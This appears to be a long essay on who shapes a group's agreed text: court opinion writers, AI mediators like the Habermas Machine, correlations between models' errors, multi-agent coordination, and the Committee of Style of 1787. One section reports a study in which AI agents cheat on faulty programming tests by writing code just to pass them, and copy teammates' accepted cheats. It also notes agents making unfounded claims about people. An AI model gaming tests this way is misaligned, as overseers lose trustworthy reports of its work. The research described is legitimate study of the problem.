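| Who controls the content | Opinion if the chief picks the writer | Opinion if the majority draws lots |
|---|---|---|
| The writer | 90 | 50, 70 or 90 |
| The median of the majority | 70 | 70 |
| The median of the court | 50 | 50 |

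If the writer has full control, drawing lots cuts the opinion's average distance from the court's median from 40 to 20. Under the other two theories it changes nothing, because the other judges already constrain the writer.

Evidence from the US Supreme Court suggests that the court's median justice does not fully control what its opinions say. Cameron, Park and Beim, in *Shaping Supreme Court Policy Through Appointments*, studied what happened when Sandra Day O'Connor replaced Potter Stewart. O'Connor's majority opinions were more conservative than Stewart's, and neither justice's opinions were at the court's median. This doesn't prove that the writer has control, because a more conservative justice tends to join more conservative majorities. Her opinions could therefore differ from her predecessor's even if the median justice in each majority decided what they said. The comparison also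 covers only one replacement, and opinions were not assigned at random.

At the Court of Justice of the European Union, a reporting judge drafts the judgment and a panel can amend it before voting. *Ideology and Agenda Setting on the Court of Justice of European Union* (2025) presents a model in which the result depends on both the reporting judge and the median judge, and the reporting judge has more influence when her colleagues would find it hard to write an alternative. In competition cases from 1990 to 2021, the court ruled more often for government intervention in the economy when left-wing governments had appointed the reporting judge and the median judge. This is again a correlation, and it concerns the direction of the rulings more than their text.

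### A court where the drafter nearly decides alone

At the Czech Constitutional Court, a drafter can decide a great deal when her colleagues are short of time. Panels of three judges rule on complaints from people who believe the state has violated their constitutional rights. One of the three, the judge rapporteur, prepares the case and drafts the decision. Pavel Rychetský, then the court's president, recalled sending his drafts to the other two electronically, and said that in 90 percent of cases the panel didn't need to meet.

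In *Zpravodajové a senáty*, Chmel (2017) analyzed 28,446 panel decisions from 2007 to 2017. About 6 percent of complaints succeeded overall, compared with 18 percent when Eliška Wagnerová drafted the decision and 3 percent when Radovan Suchánek did.

The other two judges made much less difference. If they influenced the result, a drafter should have approved more complaints when sitting with two lenient colleagues and fewer when sitting with two strict ones. Chmel classed judges as lenient or strict by their own record as drafters:

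| Drafter | Complaints upheld in all cases | Other two judges | Complaints upheld with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filip | 7.5% | Two strict judges | 6.1% |
| Rychetský | 8.2% | Two strict judges | 7.1% |
| Holländer | 5.8% | Two lenient judges | 3.8% |
| David | 6.6% | Two lenient judges | 5.4% |

The strict pair may have had a slight effect. With the lenient pairs, the drafters upheld fewer complaints than usual, the opposite of what one would expect if colleagues had much influence.

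This is striking because any other judge on the panel can block most dismissals. Most complaints end by being dismissed as clearly unfounded, which requires a unanimous panel. In the bargaining models, a unanimity rule removes most or all of the drafter's advantage. Here it does little to reduce it, probably because a judge has to study a case before she can object to the draft. The court received 4,292 new cases in 2016, and most judges were drafting 20 to 30 a month while also voting on their colleagues' cases. Trust may matter too, since the same three judges often sat together for years.

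Chmel assumes that complaints are assigned to judges at random. If that is right, the gap between 3 and 18 percent is far too large to be luck, because the margin of error for Wagnerová's 515 cases is only about three points either way. If the court instead gave certain kinds of cases to certain judges, differences between the cases could explain part of the gap. Also, Chmel measured only whether complaints succeeded, so his figures can't show whether colleagues had more influence on the written reasons.

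A lottery would not solve this court's problem, because each complaint would still have only one drafter. Chmel sees more promise in the court's decision to reshuffle its panels every two years from 2016, because judges who are less used to each other may read each other's drafts more carefully.

### Dissent

A chief judge who assigns opinions can give interesting cases to loyal colleagues and dull ones to those who cause trouble. Assigning opinions by rotation or lot removes that power but may lead to more open disagreement. With other measured differences held constant, at least one judge dissented in about 23 percent of state high court cases from 1995 to 2004 when the chief had no special power over assignments, compared with 19 percent when the chief did.

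The difference was larger where judges had heavy caseloads, and it disappeared where they never had to face voters. This fits the idea that chiefs use assignments as rewards, since a judge seeking re-election has more reason to care which opinions carry her name. But no state changed its rule at random, and courts that trust their chief with assignments may already get along better. Who is chief seems to explain agreement no better than chance, even where the chief assigns opinions.

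Fewer dissents are not necessarily an improvement either. The writer may have accommodated her colleagues, or they may be keeping quiet in the hope of a better assignment. The second would be a bad sign for a group trying to limit its drafter's power.

There seems to be no comparable evidence on delay. Drawing the writer before the vote saves the court from choosing one afterward, but the court loses some of that time whenever the writer ends up in the minority and it has to reassign the opinion.

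### A test the courts could run

Courts that already assign opinions by lot could provide a much better test of the writer's power. Researchers would record which judge drew each case and have readers who didn't know the judge's name place the finished opinion on a scale. If opinions leaned towards the views of the judge who drew the case, the draw would be the cause. The researchers would have to use the original draw even if another judge wrote the opinion, because reassignment isn't random. They would also need to know that the draw was honest, which the figures for high-profile cases put in doubt.

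The result still might not apply to a residents' association. A judge who agrees with the outcome but dislikes the reasoning can publish her own opinion, and past decisions limit what any writer can say. A neighbor who dislikes part of the association's letter usually has neither protection. But she may be able to read it more closely, since she has only one letter to review that month and the Czech judges had dozens of drafts.

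## AI mediators as separate drafters

A residents' association rarely has two letters to choose between, because each one takes somebody an evening to write. An AI system can write thirty in a minute, but if one company's model writes them all, that company has much the same power over the text as the secretary had.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts

In the Habermas Machine, one model writes candidate statements, for example 32 of them, and a second, the predictor, estimates how each member would rank them. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that the system then holds a simulated election among the candidates, with the predicted rankings as ballots. It counts the ballots by the Schulze method, which elects the candidate that would beat each of the others one on one, if such a candidate exists. The members see and vote on only the few candidates that did best.

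The 2024 experiments used groups of up to five people, and each question took about 15 minutes. When the researchers tested the parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. Whoever runs the predictor would therefore keep much of the influence even if other models wrote some of the candidate statements.

Suppose the 32 candidates cover every whole number from 34 to 65 on the playground scale, and the predictor places each of the five members 10 points too high. It will rank the texts near 60 first. If the members see only the top four, they will choose among texts from 58 to 62 and never learn that there was one at 50. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting members see and correct the predictions. They also warn that a predictor may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English, who would then have less say over what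 reaches the vote.

The system's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their size, but after the critiques it tended to give minority views extra weight. Some groups might welcome this slant, but a group that didn't probably couldn't avoid it by asking the same system for more candidate statements.

Tessler and colleagues also sketch a version for 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each group of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. One drafter would still write all 111 statements, and its slant could enter at all three levels.

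### What separate drafters can still share

If the association asks five companies for a letter each, it has five drafters in name. They may still have a good deal in common:

| What the drafters share | What can go wrong | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every draft has the same habits and blind spots | Use a different model for each draft |
| Training data | Different models learned the same mistakes | Hard to do, since companies publish little about their data |
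| Instructions | Every draft pursues the same aim | Let each operator or faction write its own |
| Summary of members' views | Whatever the summary left out is missing from every draft | Give each drafter the full opinions |
| Operator | One organization can change all the drafts at once | Use operators with no common owner or client |
| Selection rule | The same kind of draft reaches the vote, whoever wrote it | Let members choose the shortlist |

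A contract can deal with most of these. The first two are harder, because a group can choose different models but it can't easily tell whether they differ in any way that matters to the group.

### Mistakes in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. (This is Elliot Kim, not the Kim of the bargaining experiments.) It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected at random.

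Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. With other measured features held constant, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger one. Accuracy had a larger effect. The regression for the smaller collection implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer about 74 percent of the time when both are wrong. A group that picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get drafters that are unusually alike.

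Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers would tempt people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the earlier formula for averaging errors, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

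Using different models still helps more than asking the same one again. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between two different models and at 0.91 between two attempts by the same model. Thirty estimates from different models would be worth 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for thirty from a single model. Averaging across all 15 models did not reduce their bias, which would have shrunk to about a quarter if their errors had been unrelated.

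It is less clear whether a group should pay attention to model families, meaning related models from one developer. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found that 17 models from eight families, answering questions about images, were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On questions where the majority was wrong but the best model was right, counting votes within each family first raised accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points. But in the estimation study, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. The hypothesis in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) was that a checker from another family would share fewer errors with the original judge, but it didn't. Pairing a model that tended not to give a verdict with one that gave verdicts readily did help.

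All these studies score answers as right or wrong, or by their distance from a known number. A letter about parking has no correct answer, which in one respect makes the group's job easier. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. The vote didn't reliably pick out the right answer when one of the models had given it. Members choosing a letter can often tell which one suits them, so a single good draft may be enough even if the other fourteen share a mistake, provided someone shows members that draft and they read it.

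### Similar wording and similar ideas

Using several AI models as separate drafters limits the power of each only if at least one draft is different. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per model to each. They measured how similar the responses were with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. Responses from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Responses from a single model averaged above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

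These scores are less alarming than they look, because much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of those pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8. The shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity, since same-request pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did. People have long compared time to a river too, but neither study measured how similar people's responses would be.

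Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for instance by asking for a startling image from a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not reliably rise. An association could use instructions like these to get less predictable letters from a single model, but unusual phrasing does little for members who want the letter to take a different position on parking.

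Text similarity is a rough guide to position. Two letters can match in almost every word even though one supports the scheme and the other opposes it.

### Slants that cancel

Models' biases sometimes cancel out. *CoEval* (2026) used four models to grade texts and checked whether longer texts got higher scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave longer texts lower scores (a correlation of −0.18 between length and score), while SmolLM2 gave them higher scores (+0.23). The correlation for the panel's average score was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study attributes this to the models' opposite biases rather than to their coming from different companies.

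Competition between human drafters works similarly, since members at 20 and 90 bring the text to the middle but members at 70 and 90 don't. On the present evidence, models from different developers are too similar for a group to assume that their slants will cancel. The group would have to test how each model leans on the kind of question the group is deciding, then pick models that lean opposite ways. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies measured political slant in statements written for a group.

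### Who drafts and who chooses

Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, has many separate drafters. Since 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI note writers alongside the human ones. People rate the notes, and X uses a published formula to display those that win support from raters who usually disagree. The company therefore controls how users' ratings determine which notes appear. A note is also easier to reject than a group's letter, because a post doesn't need a note. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a tool called Supernotes as early evidence that drafting similar to the Habermas Machine's can improve the notes.

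*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, by Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), tested five mediators in separate simulations. In each, the mediator suggested sentences about global warming to pairs of coalitions until one coalition held a majority. All five mediators used the same OpenAI model with different instructions. The model also wrote the sentences that represented the voters' ideal positions, and a distance calculation replaced their votes. Mediators that picked the best of ten sentences needed about five rounds on average, one that wrote a single sentence needed 7.5, and one that offered random sentences needed 42. Generating more candidates with one model can therefore speed up agreement without adding a drafter.

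Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to parallel drafting. Each participant has an AI agent that interviews her, keeps notes on her views and takes part in debates for her, often while she is away. An agent can read every opinion in a debate and add a candidate statement if it finds an important position missing. All the agents then rank all the candidates, and the site combines the rankings using the Schulze method. By the time of the study, the site had 159 agents and 140 debates.

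Participants can use an agent that the site runs on a Google model, or bring their own, running on any model. Outside agents did not make the opinions more varied. The average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745 for the site's agents and 0.747 for the outside ones, which presumably used a wider range of models. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. When an agent first interviewed its participant about the topic, the average similarity fell to 0.649, though that figure is based on only 33 opinions. Asking participants more questions may increase variety more than using more models.

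Agents control the selection as well as the drafting. A participant can edit anything her agent has written, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's agents, only 8 had ever revised one. The site also has some influence, because it puts each new candidate in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents move it.

Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others on ten debates. Two AI judges looked at each statement from every participant's point of view and decided whether it represented her better than a statement that a model had written in one attempt. Three of the methods bear directly on who should draft:

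| Who wrote the drafts that the agents ranked | Wins, according to GPT judge | Wins, according to Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| The agents, looking for common ground (the site's method) | 62% | 93% |
| One model, asked for 15 different approaches | 24% | 36% |
| The agents, each starting from its own participant's view | 20% | 37% |

Many agents did better than one model here, but only when they looked for common ground. The drafts in the bottom row were two to three times as varied as those produced with the site's usual instructions, but the winning drafts still did badly. The instructions for that row told agents not to give up their participant's perspective for the sake of agreement, so they had no reason to move towards the middle, whereas a drafter who wants to win does.

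The comparison doesn't show whether several drafters are better than one. The site's agents had weeks to add and rank statements, and the same Google model wrote most of the text in all three rows. The two judges disagreed widely about how good the site's method was, and no participant voted on the results.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

If each member has her own AI agent, the agents have to deal with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator agent that serves everyone. The study used five recent models and 77 scenarios in which people shared a computing budget, a software release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

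The coordinator got better results for the group in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value even though they could exchange messages, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, a smaller share of the agents did anything.

The group orders and bookings, which any agent could edit, are the closest equivalent to a shared text. One participant had made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did, and in most team runs at least one agent made a change that violated it. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of the runs it had not yet received the message when it placed the order. In more than half of the runs with the Claude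 models, agents also made unfounded claims about people.

Better rules closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues reran team orders that had failed. Opus 5 honored the request in 73 percent of reruns when they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 percent when they changed nothing. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 71 to 95 percent, above the original coordinator's 84 percent.

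These results give a reason not to let five AI drafters edit one letter together. They give less reason to avoid having each drafter write a complete letter and the group vote on them, because separate drafters can't overwrite each other's work. The results also don't measure drafting power. The coordinator had no stake in the outcome, and the comparison measured only how much the group got done, so an honest secretary with no opinion on parking would also do well in it.

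### Letting drafters see each other's work

Drafters who can read each other's texts may learn from them, but they may also copy the wrong things. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with about 20,000 AI agents in 17 experiments. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program failed it. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code just to pass the test.

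In the first experiment, 7 percent of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheat was a weak remedy. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated.

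A drafter's version of this might be a phrase that raises the predictor's score without making members like the text any better. If drafters can see which text won the last round, one such trick could soon be in every draft. Throwing out the text afterward may be too late, because the other drafters have already read it. This is another reason to keep drafts sealed until the deadline, which also makes deals between drafters harder.

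Between rounds, the group could also start fresh copies of its drafters. When agents had seen a cheat accepted, they cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent among agents who had not seen a cheat accepted. Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after an honest agent posted a warning and 2 after a second warning.

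The models differed far more here than in the studies of factual errors. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So two developers' models may share most of their factual mistakes and still behave differently when they could cheat. But every task was a programming problem, and nobody knows yet whether tricks spread as easily among agents writing letters.

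Some evidence also suggests that models gain little from discussing their drafts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites a benchmark in which picking the best of several answers did six times as well as the best procedure for having models deliberate, and cost less.

### Faction-run and neutral drafters

A group that wants several AI drafters can let each faction run its own or hire separate operators, each to serve the whole group. The two arrangements protect the group in different ways.

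Neutral drafters help only if they make different mistakes, and a group can't count on that just because their models come from different companies.

Drafters run by factions are meant to be biased. Their opposing aims protect the group, and the factions can set those aims through instructions even if they all use the same model. In the playground example, AI drafters working for the members at 20 and 90 would both have reason to write 50. On Habermolt, each agent represents one person, but the site tells the agents to look for common ground, so they are closer to neutral drafters that each know one member well.

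Having drafters with opposing aims doesn't correct an error they share about what the group wants. If both factions' models estimate that the median member is at 60, both factions will propose 60, and it will pass because the median member, who is actually at 50, prefers it to the reversion of 30. A faction that can't afford a good model, or has nobody to instruct one, may also lack a competitive draft.

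The group could use both neutral and factional drafters. If only the factions at 70 and 90 have drafters, the result is 70. If a neutral drafter then joins and aims for 50 but writes 58, the result is 58, because neither faction can beat that with a higher number. A neutral draft can therefore be useful even when it misses its target by some distance, provided the members can vote on it.

None of these studies compares one AI mediator with several separately run ones on a statement that people then accept or reject. The comparison would not be hard to set up. Researchers could collect opinions from real groups and give each group nine drafts. The drafts would come from one mediator, from three neutral ones run by separate operators, or from three that each follow a faction's instructions. Members would vote on all nine directly, without a predictor, and then accept or reject the winner.

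The researchers could also deliberately slant one drafter, for example by telling it to favor higher spending, and measure how much of that slant ends up in the text the group adopts. Comparing the models with each other wouldn't reveal a slant they all share, so testing for one would require human drafters as well.

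## The cost in time and in coherence of the text

A group that votes on nine drafts, as in the experiment just proposed, has to read all nine. AI systems can write them in seconds, but the members still read at the same speed. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, reviewed 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, and older people and second-language readers are slower.

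Suppose 100 participants read a 400-word draft at 240 words a minute. Each of them needs 1 minute 40 seconds, so one draft takes 2.8 person-hours and five take 13.9. That is before anyone has said a word about them, and talk is expensive. A half-hour meeting of 100 people costs 50 person-hours, so the number of meetings matters more than the number of drafts:

| Procedure | Texts each member reads | Reading (person-hours) | Reading plus a half-hour meeting per round |
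|---|---|---|---|
| Single lottery | 1 | 2.8 | 52.8 |
| New drafter after each rejection, 87% of texts pass | 1.15 on average | 3.2 | 60.7 |
| New drafter after each rejection, 63% of texts pass | 1.6 on average | 4.4 | 83.8 |
| Three fixed rounds | 3 | 8.3 | 158.3 |
| Five parallel drafts | 5 | 13.9 | 63.9 |

The pass rates come from first texts in Kim's experiments, under majority rule and under unanimity in groups of seven. A group of 100 that needed unanimity would surely have a much lower pass rate. The row for fixed rounds applies if members remember the text that won the previous vote. If they reread it each time, three rounds also take five readings.

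Parallel drafting needs the most reading but only one meeting. Even if comparing five texts made that meeting last almost an hour and a half, the total would be no higher than for three rounds. It also finishes weeks sooner, since five people who each need a week to write can all write in the same week.

AI changes the time spent writing, which the table leaves out. If a person takes three hours to write a draft, five drafts take 15 person-hours, slightly more than 100 people spend reading them. The five neighbors in the residents' association need only 42 minutes in total to read all five, so having AI write the drafts saves nearly all the time. A larger group still has to do the reading, and the total reading time grows with every member and every draft. Thirty AI-written letters would take each member 50 minutes to read.

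A group can save reading time by choosing 15 members at random to read all five drafts and pick two for everyone else to read. That cuts the reading from 13.9 person-hours to 6.8, and it keeps the chair from choosing the shortlist. Having an AI system summarize the drafts would also save time, but whoever runs it could make one draft sound better than another.

### Clauses that pass separately and conflict

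A group could also have each member draft one clause. Each clause is short, everyone gets a turn, and nobody controls the whole text. But the clauses may contradict each other even if every member is consistent.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are writing a town's budget policy. The budget balances now, and taxes are the town's only income. Alice wants to spend more without raising taxes, and would borrow the difference. Bob wants no new taxes and no deficit, so he would leave spending alone. Carol wants to spend more and would raise taxes to pay for it. They draft one clause each:

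| Clause | Drafter | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend more | Alice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raise no taxes | Bob | Yes | Yes | No |
| Balance the budget | Carol | No | Yes | Yes |

All three clauses pass by two votes to one, and the town can't carry out the result.

All three clauses also pass in a group of more than three members if everyone holds one of these three views and no view has the support of half the group. The danger is therefore greatest in a badly divided group, which is also where members are most likely to insist on taking turns.

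List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. They wanted a rule that turns members' views into a group view that answers every question, doesn't contradict itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted. They asked three things of the rule:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and logically consistent.
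- It treats all members alike.
- It decides every question in the same way, looking only at what members think about that question.

No rule can do all of this. Requiring unanimity for each clause, for instance, would keep the town from contradicting itself, but only because no clause would pass and the town would have no policy.

Voting on separate points can even commit a group to something that every member opposes. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on the conditions and then draws the conclusion, it will give up the pay rise. The same could happen to a residents'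 association that votes on a letter paragraph by paragraph and then asks for whatever the approved paragraphs imply.

### Ways around the contradiction

List and Pettit describe several escapes, each of which gives up one of the conditions. If members' views line up from left to right, with all the supporters of each clause on one side of its opponents, majority voting is safe. With an odd number of members, the result is exactly what the middle member believes. Alice, Bob and Carol can't be lined up like this. Each of them is the only opponent of one clause, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, and it has only two ends.

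The group could also settle some clauses first and make the rest fit. The town avoids a contradiction if it rules out any clause that conflicts with those already passed. But then the order decides the policy:

| Clauses that come up first | Clause ruled out | Whose policy the town adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and taxes | Balance the budget | Alice's |
| Taxes and balance | Spend more | Bob's |
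| Spending and balance | Raise no taxes | Carol's |

If members vote for the clauses they like, whoever sets the order can choose any of the three policies without writing any of the text, and so has the same power that turns and lotteries were supposed to limit.

Voting on whole texts is a simpler solution. If Alice, Bob and Carol each write a complete policy, each text will be consistent, and so will the winner, but the group may still have trouble choosing. Suppose each of them ranks their own text first, and Alice ranks Carol's second, Carol ranks Bob's second and Bob ranks Alice's second. A majority then prefers Alice's text to Carol's, Carol's to Bob's, and Bob's to Alice's. List and Pettit's companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, compares this kind of cycle with the contradictory clauses. The cycle is the milder problem for a group that needs a usable text, because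 the town can carry out any of the three policies, even one it picks by lot.

When members draft clauses in turn, nobody is responsible for how the clauses fit together. A single drafter can also produce an incoherent text. If she wants votes, she may promise higher spending, no new taxes and a balanced budget, since each promise is popular. But she has to put her name to all three, and a rival can point out that they conflict.

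A drawback of whole texts is that they let a drafter attach something she wants to something the majority needs. Parallel drafting limits this, since a rival drafter can offer the popular part alone.

### What is known about texts with several authors

There is little direct evidence on how much coherence suffers when the author changes. None of the studies below includes the obvious experiment, which is to give the same task to single writers and to writers taking turns, then count the contradictions and time the work.

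Wikipedia gives some idea of what happens when very many people write with no final editor. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from the English edition. Their AI tool flagged 44 as possibly contradicting something elsewhere in Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3 percent of the sample. The true rate is probably higher, since the tool misses some contradictions. In a larger collection of contradictions, over half were disagreements about numbers, often by exactly one, as with dates, and 17.5 percent were outright logical contradictions. The study had no single-author encyclopedia for comparison, and most of these errors have more to do with carelessness about facts than with competing aims.

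An experiment with AI writers comes closer to drafting by clause. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared 960 pairs of stories by six models. For one story in each pair, the model got all its instructions at once, and for the other it got them piece by piece. With all six models, the stories written from complete instructions followed them better and scored higher for structure and coherence. The piecemeal stories scored higher for originality overall. The same model wrote each story from start to finish, so the loss of coherence came from not knowing the whole task at the start. A member who drafts the first clause of a letter doesn't know the whole task either, and a change of author would presumably reduce coherence further.

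Writers interviewed for *NarrativeLoom* (2026) expected mixed styles to make a text less coherent. One said that different styles in a single story end up "clashing with each other." But the same writers complained that AI systems with a single voice were repetitive. A few opinions about fiction are also weak evidence of how a letter about parking would turn out.

The group can't count on members to notice a contradiction before the vote. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research showing that people are bad at spotting contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the conflicting sentences are far apart. Software can help. In Semnani and colleagues' study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7 percent more contradictions in the same time with an AI tool than with their usual tools.

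### When changing the lead helps

Rotation can also improve joint work, at least when the partners are good at different things. Davis and Eisenhardt (2011), in *Rotating Leadership and Collaborative Innovation*, followed eight technology projects, each run by two large computing or communications companies. In four of them, control over decisions passed back and forth three or four times, and all four were highly innovative. One project mixed rotation with dominance by one partner, and its results fell between those of the rotating projects and the other three. In those three, one partner dominated or both had to agree on everything, and they did poorly. The rotating projects led to 13 to 19 patent applications each, compared with four to nine for the rest.

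One project was a secure networking system built by two firms that the study calls Rosalind and Prospero. Prospero, which made the applications, led the design. It then handed control to Rosalind, because only Rosalind could rewrite its own operating system, and took control back when the work returned to applications. Later, when a failed acquisition distracted Prospero's executives for weeks, Rosalind took over without being asked and kept the project on schedule.

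Requiring agreement on everything had its own drawbacks. In a wireless project, two firms talked at length and each thought they had settled whether one would use the other's certification process, but they had understood opposite things.

Eight projects is a small sample, and Davis and Eisenhardt developed their categories from the same cases they used to compare results. Success may also make partners more willing to hand over control. The rotating projects took longer, about 36 months on average compared with 23 for the others, although a failing project may simply end sooner. The study also measured technology, where customers complain if the parts don't work together, whereas a letter whose parts fit together badly can go out without anyone noticing.

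The successful partners changed the lead when the next task suited the other firm, not on a fixed schedule. European governments, which hand over the text every six months, have tried to smooth the handover by linking successive presidencies. A residents' association could copy the firms by letting the member who knows traffic law draft the legal section, but it would then be dividing the text by topic again, and someone would have to make the sections fit together.

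### The final editor

Groups usually have one person edit the final text to remove contradictions and even out the style. Because she is the last to write before the vote, often when everyone wants to go home, she may end up with the power that the group had divided among the earlier drafters.

A famous dispute about such an editor concerns the US Constitution. On September 8, 1787, after more than three months of debate, the delegates in Philadelphia elected a five-member Committee of Style to revise the style of what they had agreed and arrange the articles. Gouverneur Morris, a delegate from Pennsylvania, wrote the committee's draft. The committee reported on September 12, and the delegates approved the text with a few changes on September 15.

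The committee condensed 23 articles into seven, and *Gouverneur Morris and Contemporary America* praises Morris's draft as clearer than the wordy earlier one. But Treanor (2021), in *The Case of the Dishonest Scrivener*, compared the committee's text with what the delegates had adopted and found fifteen substantive changes. He argues that Morris made them covertly to win back points he had lost in debate. Many of the changes favored a stronger national government, and the Federalists, the party that wanted one, relied on the new wording in disputes over the following decade.

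The earlier preamble spoke for the people of the separate states, listed by name, while the new one began "We the People of the United States" and listed national purposes. A smaller change affected the clause giving Congress the power to collect taxes, "to pay the debts and provide for the common defence and general welfare." The committee's draft had a semicolon before those words instead of the comma that appears in the signed Constitution, which made it easier to read them as a separate power to do anything for the general welfare. Shortly before, Morris had told three other delegates that he read the clause broadly, and they had disagreed.

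Morris himself supplied some of the evidence in an 1814 letter. He recalled that, when writing the part on the courts, he had needed to choose phrases "which expressing my own notions would not alarm others," and he said he had treated no other part this way.

### The case for Morris

David Schwartz thinks the charge of dishonesty is unfair. In *Framing the Framer* (Schwartz, 2022), he points out that the committee could only propose a text, and that the delegates had three days to read about 4,500 words. Morris had four colleagues, who met on three days and could check his work. The delegates clearly read some of it closely. The committee had added a ban on state laws "altering or impairing the obligation of contracts." Treanor says the delegates had earlier rejected such a ban, while Schwartz says they had left the question open. Either way, they discussed the new clause, and the final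 version drops the words "altering or."

Schwartz even reverses the semicolon story. A committee had read the original clause aloud, so the delegates probably never saw its comma. They saw the semicolon in print and approved it. Someone then changed it to a comma before the signing two days later, apparently without telling them. If Schwartz is right, the delegates never voted on the comma, and whoever prepares the final copy also has a little of the editor's power.

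Three days was enough time to read the draft. At the average reading speed Brysbaert gives, 4,500 words take 19 minutes. But to find the changes, the delegates needed a reliable record to compare the draft with, and Schwartz's own research suggests that they had none. They had voted on 269 motions in five weeks. The amendments were handwritten, the delegates had mostly heard them read aloud, and the secretary's marked-up copy had gaps.

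The lack of an agreed earlier text also counts in Morris's favor, since even an honest editor would have had to guess at some of the wording. His intentions will probably stay in dispute. His four colleagues were a weaker safeguard than they seem, though, because by Schwartz's account at least two, Alexander Hamilton and Rufus King, shared his Federalist views and so had little reason to object.

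### Limits on an editor

A modern group can easily avoid the delegates' problem by adopting one complete text before editing starts and using software to mark every change afterwards. If the editor changes 40 words, 100 members need a total of 17 minutes to read the changes, compared with 2.8 hours to reread a whole 400-word text.

Marks show that the wording has changed, but members still have to work out what the change does. Before the Committee of Style existed, Morris openly proposed a clause giving Congress power over the territory of the United States, and the delegates adopted it without discussing its implications. In 1803 he wrote that he had meant it to keep newly acquired lands from becoming states, and that clearer wording would have met strong opposition. Marking the clause would not have shown the delegates what he intended. The editor should therefore have to explain each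 substantive change, and members who distrust her could ask someone from another faction, or that faction's AI system, what else the change might mean.

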